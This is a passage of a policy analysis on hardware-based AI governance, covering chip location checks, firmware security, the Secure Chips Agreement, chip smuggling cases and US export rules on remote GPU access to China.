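Small models escape hardware controls because ordinary computers can run them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act explicitly excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, such as cameras that run AI themselves. That exemption makes sense in a law about smuggling data-centre chips, but a safety standard with the same exemption would miss models that run on gaming computers. According to the Epoch AI finding mentioned earlier, these models match the best ones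 from a year or less before. Removing the exemption would put controls in millions of people's homes.

A standard built into new chips would also miss the chips already sold. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, and older chips can stay in use for years after that. As with tankers, the standard would not take full effect until owners had replaced most of the old equipment. Owners who wanted to avoid it would also have a reason to keep their old chips longer.

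These gaps may be tolerable for harms that need tens of thousands of chips, because old chips and gaming cards are poorly suited to training a leading model. However, a large enough stock of old data-centre chips could still train one. The gaps are far more damaging when one person could cause a disaster with a model stripped of its safeguards.

### How much of it is really hardware

Many of these mechanisms depend on firmware, the software built into a device to control its basic functions. According to R Street, CSET chose firmware for signing location replies as a compromise between ordinary software and a new hardware feature. Ordinary software would be the cheapest of the three options but the least secure, while a new hardware feature would be the most secure but can't be added to existing chips.

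A chip maker can change the firmware on existing chips by sending out an update. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thinks this wouldn't take Nvidia much work. But the update only works if someone installs it. A company that depends on Nvidia for support probably would, but a smuggler has good reason not to.

A chip can check that firmware carries its maker's signature before running it, so owners can't simply run their own. This protection depends on the maker's security as well as the physical chip. A stolen signing key or a badly tested update could defeat it, and Nvidia's accidental removal of its mining limiter shows that such mistakes happen.

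The cost of an attack depends on whether it must be repeated for each chip. If an attacker has to open each chip and risk destroying it, the cost recurs every time. If the attacker finds a flaw in the firmware, the same method may work on every chip of that model. For illustration, if tampering cost $20,000 per chip, an attacker would have to spend $200 million on a data centre with 10,000 chips. A firmware flaw that cost $5 million to find would reduce this to $500 per chip, and the average would fall further if the attacker used the flaw on another data centre.

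Chip owners can also work on a chip inside their own building for months, whereas many people would see a shipyard remove a tanker's tanks. Inspections and timed replies can make tampering riskier, particularly for a company that needs new chips or repairs. They deter a government less if it protects the people who tamper.

### The Clipper chip and the power to switch things off

Critics of location verification compare it to the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Government agencies would have held keys that let the authorities listen to the calls. Opponents feared that officials would abuse this access and that others might get hold of the keys.

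The Clipper chip also had a technical problem. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while supplying false data in place of the information the authorities needed to unlock a call. Users could therefore block the government's access even though it was built into a physical chip. Few people bought the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

Supporters of location checks have a good answer to the privacy comparison. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that timed replies would reveal neither a chip's exact position nor what customers were doing with it. Supporters also compare the checks to iPhones, which already report their location and which owners can disable remotely after a theft. This comparison is less reassuring because phone owners choose to use these features, while a government would impose chip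 tracking on owners who might not want it.

The reply also works only for mechanisms that can't inspect the workload. To tell whether a data centre was running a dangerous model, a regulator would need to know much more than where its chips were. Attestation could limit what the regulator learns to a hash, but meters that keep detailed records, or searches of customers' files, would be closer to what the Clipper chip's opponents feared. The mechanisms that could do most to enforce AI safety therefore tend to raise the strongest privacy objections.

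R Street also argues that connecting a chip's secure area to a network would give attackers a new way in and undermine the reason for having the area. Attackers could also overload the landmarks or interfere with their timing. How serious this is depends on the design. The surrounding computer could pass the landmark's request to the chip and return the signed response, so the secure area wouldn't necessarily need its own connection. But any extra code can contain mistakes, and a mistake in so many valuable chips would be serious.

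Licences raise a different concern, because whoever issues them can shut down a data centre by refusing to renew them. A government might do this to stop a dangerous training run or to win a trade dispute. The draft of the Chip Security Act that CSIS analysed avoided the problem by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. It also postponed a decision on slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

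Location checks don't require kill switches or backdoors, but foreign buyers may not trust another country's government to stop at location checks. Transformer reports that after Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, the company declared that they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued against adding any. When the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users could switch to another model, but an expired chip licence would stop every model in the data centre, including any that a hospital was using.

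## Whether a hardware-based AI standard would itself spread and hold

A chip can enforce a standard only on the people who use it. A country that distrusts chips with American controls can buy other chips, if good enough ones exist, and a company that can't legally buy the controlled chips may buy them from smugglers. A hardware standard therefore has to spread and last, just as a software standard does.

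### Few makers, and chips as a reward

Very few companies make advanced chips. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each product on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start a register of the most advanced AI chips. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is this advanced, so the register could leave out the chips in phones and washing machines.

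Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't comply with international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that regulated their leading AI developers to an agreed standard. A new International AI Agency would help set the standard and check compliance. A country that fell short could regain access by correcting the problem.

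The plan has four stages. Governments would first register the chips, then record who was responsible for each one and audit the records at random. Next they would require mechanisms such as location checks in new chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the last stage. The first three stages would also help enforce existing export controls, so governments could start without committing to the fourth.

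The threat of exclusion is serious because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. They go out of date quickly, and a company that can't buy the next generation falls behind. Belfield also expects countries that regulate their own developers to refuse chips to a "compute haven" that doesn't, much as they might object to a tax haven.

### Chips that carry their rules with them

Gomes argues that if manufacturers put a tamper-resistant module in every new chip, the rules would apply wherever the chip went, even to a hostile buyer. The chip would still need to renew its permission to run after crossing the border, when an ordinary export ban no longer has any effect on it.

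The initial rules would be modest, and none would require a model to have safeguards. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to stop people from copying them secretly. Chips would also report their compliance periodically and lose some capability if they failed to report.

Gomes thinks adoption is a bigger obstacle than engineering, and suggests easing export restrictions for manufacturers whose chips have certified safety features. There are precedents for selling chips on conditions. Since 2007 the United States has let approved foreign buyers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The second case is not very encouraging, because the condition was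 a payment rather than a safety measure.

When national rules differ too much, companies push governments to harmonise them, and Gomes sees a similar logic behind the spread of international aviation standards. Chip makers would probably also prefer one standard to several. But countries can refuse to let an unsafe foreign airline land, whereas a data centre that serves its own country needs no foreign permission to operate. Once it has its chips, it can ignore foreign standards unless it depends on foreign updates, customers or replacements.

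### How much of this is tipping

Nvidia's chips have a network externality. Developers write much of their software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and each new user gives others more reason to improve and learn the tools. But a safety part wouldn't add to this benefit, and a buyer who disabled it could keep using CUDA unless Nvidia made the tools stop working on altered chips.

The CUDA network could still help a standard spread. If Nvidia put the safety part in every chip, buyers who wanted CUDA would get the part whether or not they wanted it. The standard could then spread through one company's decision instead of thousands of buyers' decisions.

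CUDA may be less attractive to people who only want to run a finished model. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days, not years. Switching from American chips to Chinese ones may be harder, especially for a company that trains its own models, but software doesn't seem to tie every user to one kind of chip.

A country's incentive to join the Secure Chips Agreement depends on how much of the world's chip supply the members control. A country that joins gets the same chips whether 5 other buyers have joined or 50, so access to chips isn't a network externality. If a good supplier stays outside, every buyer has less reason to join. The agreement would therefore work more like the Montreal Protocol's threatened trade ban than like the spread of unleaded petrol, and it would depend on the sellers continuing to act together.

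### Buyers who don't want the safety part

China has already objected to this kind of safety hardware. In April 2025 the United States banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. It later reversed the ban, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

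On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors (Fortune, 2025).

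The Chip Security Act was still only a bill when the prospect of compulsory tracking made China's regulator suspicious of chips already on sale, including the H20. China objected again in July 2026, when American lawmakers moved to put the Act into the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as an escalation in the two countries' rivalry.

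Like China, American allies might avoid governed chips. Gomes cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could deter them.

American companies disagree about how location tracking would affect chip sales. Three firms that develop it, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told Congress that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, says that opponents such as the Semiconductor Industry Association fear losing exports. Both sides have a commercial interest, and both could be right, because a country suspected of smuggling might accept tracking to get chips, while one with another supplier might refuse.

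A change to the earlier example with ten states shows how a rival supplier affects tipping. Suppose there are two networks of chips, and each state gains 2 for every other state in its own network. The networks cost the same to join, except that the governed one costs 6 more because of its safety part. If *m* other states use governed chips, the remaining 9 − *m* use the rival's. A state then prefers governed chips only if

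2*m* − 6 > 2(9 − *m*)

which means that *m* must be more than 6. Governed chips need seven other adopters to win over the next state, while the rival's chips need only four. Without the safety part, each would need five. Better performance could make up for this disadvantage. If governed chips were so much faster that each state valued the difference at 6, the two networks would be level again.

### How good China's own chips are

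Several Chinese chip makers are working closely with the country's AI developers. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released a new model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chip makers had it running on their products the same day. In August 2025, DeepSeek had released a model using a data format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips.

However, running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and Chinese developers still work hard to get Nvidia's chips. The US government says Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, bought servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, notes that this reportedly meant getting round Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. According to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot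 AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, Bloomberg later reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

The price of smuggled chips suggests demand is high. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips at $2.8 million in November 2026. Buyers would hardly pay that, or risk trouble with two governments, if they could easily get equally good Chinese chips. The price doesn't show whether Chinese chips are worse, too scarce or both, but for now they seem to be a poor substitute when training leading models.

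The Moonshot case also shows that a government and its companies can want different things. Beijing may reject foreign controls that a Chinese developer would gladly accept in exchange for better chips. But a developer that has already broken two countries' rules to get its chips may not leave the controls switched on.

### Models, clouds and chips sold together

A rival supplier can win customers with a better package even if its chip isn't the best. Sharma argues that China is repeating the strategy that made Huawei the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Chinese companies give away a good open-weight model, then sell the cloud services, chips and training that go with it. A country can keep the model forever, but it depends on the supplier for the next one.

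Such a dependence can be expensive to undo. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese telecoms equipment from rural American networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work remains unfinished six years later.

Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. If those people learn to use Huawei's systems and build on them, their countries will have more reason to buy Huawei's chips, whether or not the chips meet a safety standard.

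This rival network is still fairly weak. A country that can move its models to American chips in days isn't locked in, and Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately build on both Chinese and American ones. The United States can also push back. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

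American policy has given countries a reason to keep a second supplier. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy, then abandoned them in May. Some countries may now want Chinese chips as insurance, even if they are slower. Chinese chips could have hidden controls too, so the safest choice for such a country might be to buy from both suppliers to avoid depending on either one.

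### Smuggled chips

A chip standard also has to deal with people who get the chips without accepting its conditions. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. The table lists C4ADS's findings alongside two cases that American prosecutors brought, one described by Gomes and the other by Sputnik.

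| Evidence | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 | $1.7 million |
| 50 shipments diverted to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million |
| Smuggling network broken up by American authorities | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million |
| Servers and AI technology that three people allegedly sent to China | Charged in March 2026 | $2.5 billion |

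The sums that C4ADS traced are far smaller than those in the criminal cases. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. The $2.5 billion figure is an allegation, and it includes whole servers, so it can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

Even the smaller criminal case involved a useful amount of computing power. At the earlier price of $37,500 per chip, $160 million would buy about 4,300 chips. A developer with all of them could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about ten weeks, though the leading models now need far more. When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments held that smuggling was fairly small and insignificant, a view that is harder to defend now.

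C4ADS also looked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and may have Chinese owners. The United States suspects it of diverting chips to China and has opened a criminal investigation. Nobody has shown how much of the hardware reached China. Megaspeed rented out chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, so they could use the hardware without bringing it into China.

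The Megaspeed affair shows a weakness in relying on a few companies and officials. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former leader. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice Departments responded that their investigation started in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

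Controls in the chips could make smuggling harder, but somebody would still have to be willing to act on what the chips reported, even when doing so was awkward for trade or diplomacy.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies had an easier option than smuggling chips, because American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling them computing power (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway through a subsidiary in Singapore. That subsidiary provided 73 per cent of the data centre company's 2025 revenue (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Moonshot reportedly wanted at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe (Dobler, 2026, *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*).

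The export rule mentioned earlier, which took effect on 19 November, was meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, so renting through Singapore no longer avoids the export controls.

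"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each, or 330 B200s, which score about 36,000 each. ByteDance's chips in Norway were about six times the limit, and the 8,000 chips that Moonshot wanted would have been about 24 times the limit. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that work together as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

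A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres. That might be enough to fine-tune models or run them for users, but probably not to train a large one.

The restrictions may already be having an effect. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

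These forecasts come from unnamed people only a week after the rule began, and they combine the effects of two different policies. They are still reasonable evidence that controlling chips gives the United States some power over leading Chinese developers, but not that those developers would accept a safety standard in return for chips, because no one has offered them that deal. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so Moonshot couldn't escape it by putting better safeguards in Kimi.

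### How long the leverage might last

Belfield argued in 2024 that the concentration of chip making was unlikely to end soon, because it had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that China's own supply chain was "years if not decades away". Moonshot expects difficulty without foreign chips, which suggests that this assessment was still broadly right in late 2026.

A hardware standard would need chip supply to stay concentrated for a long time. Redesigning chips and replacing old ones takes years, so a standard agreed in 2027 might first appear in chips around 2030 and cover most data centres only several years later. If China could supply good chips to the rest of the world by the early 2030s, buyers would have an alternative before the standard had taken full effect.

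Using access to chips as leverage may also speed up the search for substitutes. Belfield admits that restrictions encourage smuggling, domestic chip making and algorithms that need less computing power, but replies that existing export controls already do this. That reply is a fair defence of adding a safety standard to controls that will exist anyway, but it is less reassuring about how long the standard would last.

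Better algorithms could weaken the standard even if no one builds a new chip factory. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Belfield acknowledges that there would be much less reason for the agreement if such improvements became large enough, or if developers learned to train leading models across many separate sites.

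### Whether agreement has to come first

The United States and its allies could start a chip standard without China. It might work well for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips and have few alternatives of the same quality. Belfield expects these countries to resent the conditions, but they might accept them anyway, which would bring their leading AI projects under the standard.

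The standard would do much less about open-weight models, because the most capable ones come from China. If Chinese developers stayed outside the standard and kept publishing their weights, people in member countries could download models that didn't comply with it. Governed chips could block those models only by blocking all unapproved weights, which would be unworkable for most users.

The promise of chips can't persuade China to join the Secure Chips Agreement unless the United States is willing to sell them. Belfield intends the agreement to offer China a way out of export controls, much as joining the Montreal Protocol let a country avoid the threatened trade ban. But the United States currently aims to stay ahead of China in AI, and it would give up some of that lead by selling China the best chips once China had adopted good safety rules. The offer is therefore least credible to China,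 whose participation matters most after that of the United States.

If the two countries agreed, tipping would hardly be necessary. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between them would cover roughly 90 per cent of this computing power. If both also put the same checks in the chips they exported, buyers elsewhere would have almost no other suppliers.

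The hard part would be getting countries to agree. Each would want the other's chips controlled and its own left free, which is a prisoners' dilemma. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect adequate monitoring across major political divides to be very difficult, though they think the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced AI.

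Some features of Gomes's design could make an agreement easier. Shutting down a chip would require digital signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to authorise their use. China could hold one of the keys, so the United States couldn't switch off a Chinese data centre on its own. The method of checking compliance would also be public, so Chinese manufacturers could build the module themselves.

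None of this would help much if China saw the module mainly as a way to deny it chips. The Chip Security Act would use location checks for that purpose. If the United States first uses those checks to enforce an embargo and later calls them a safety standard, China will have good reason to refuse them.
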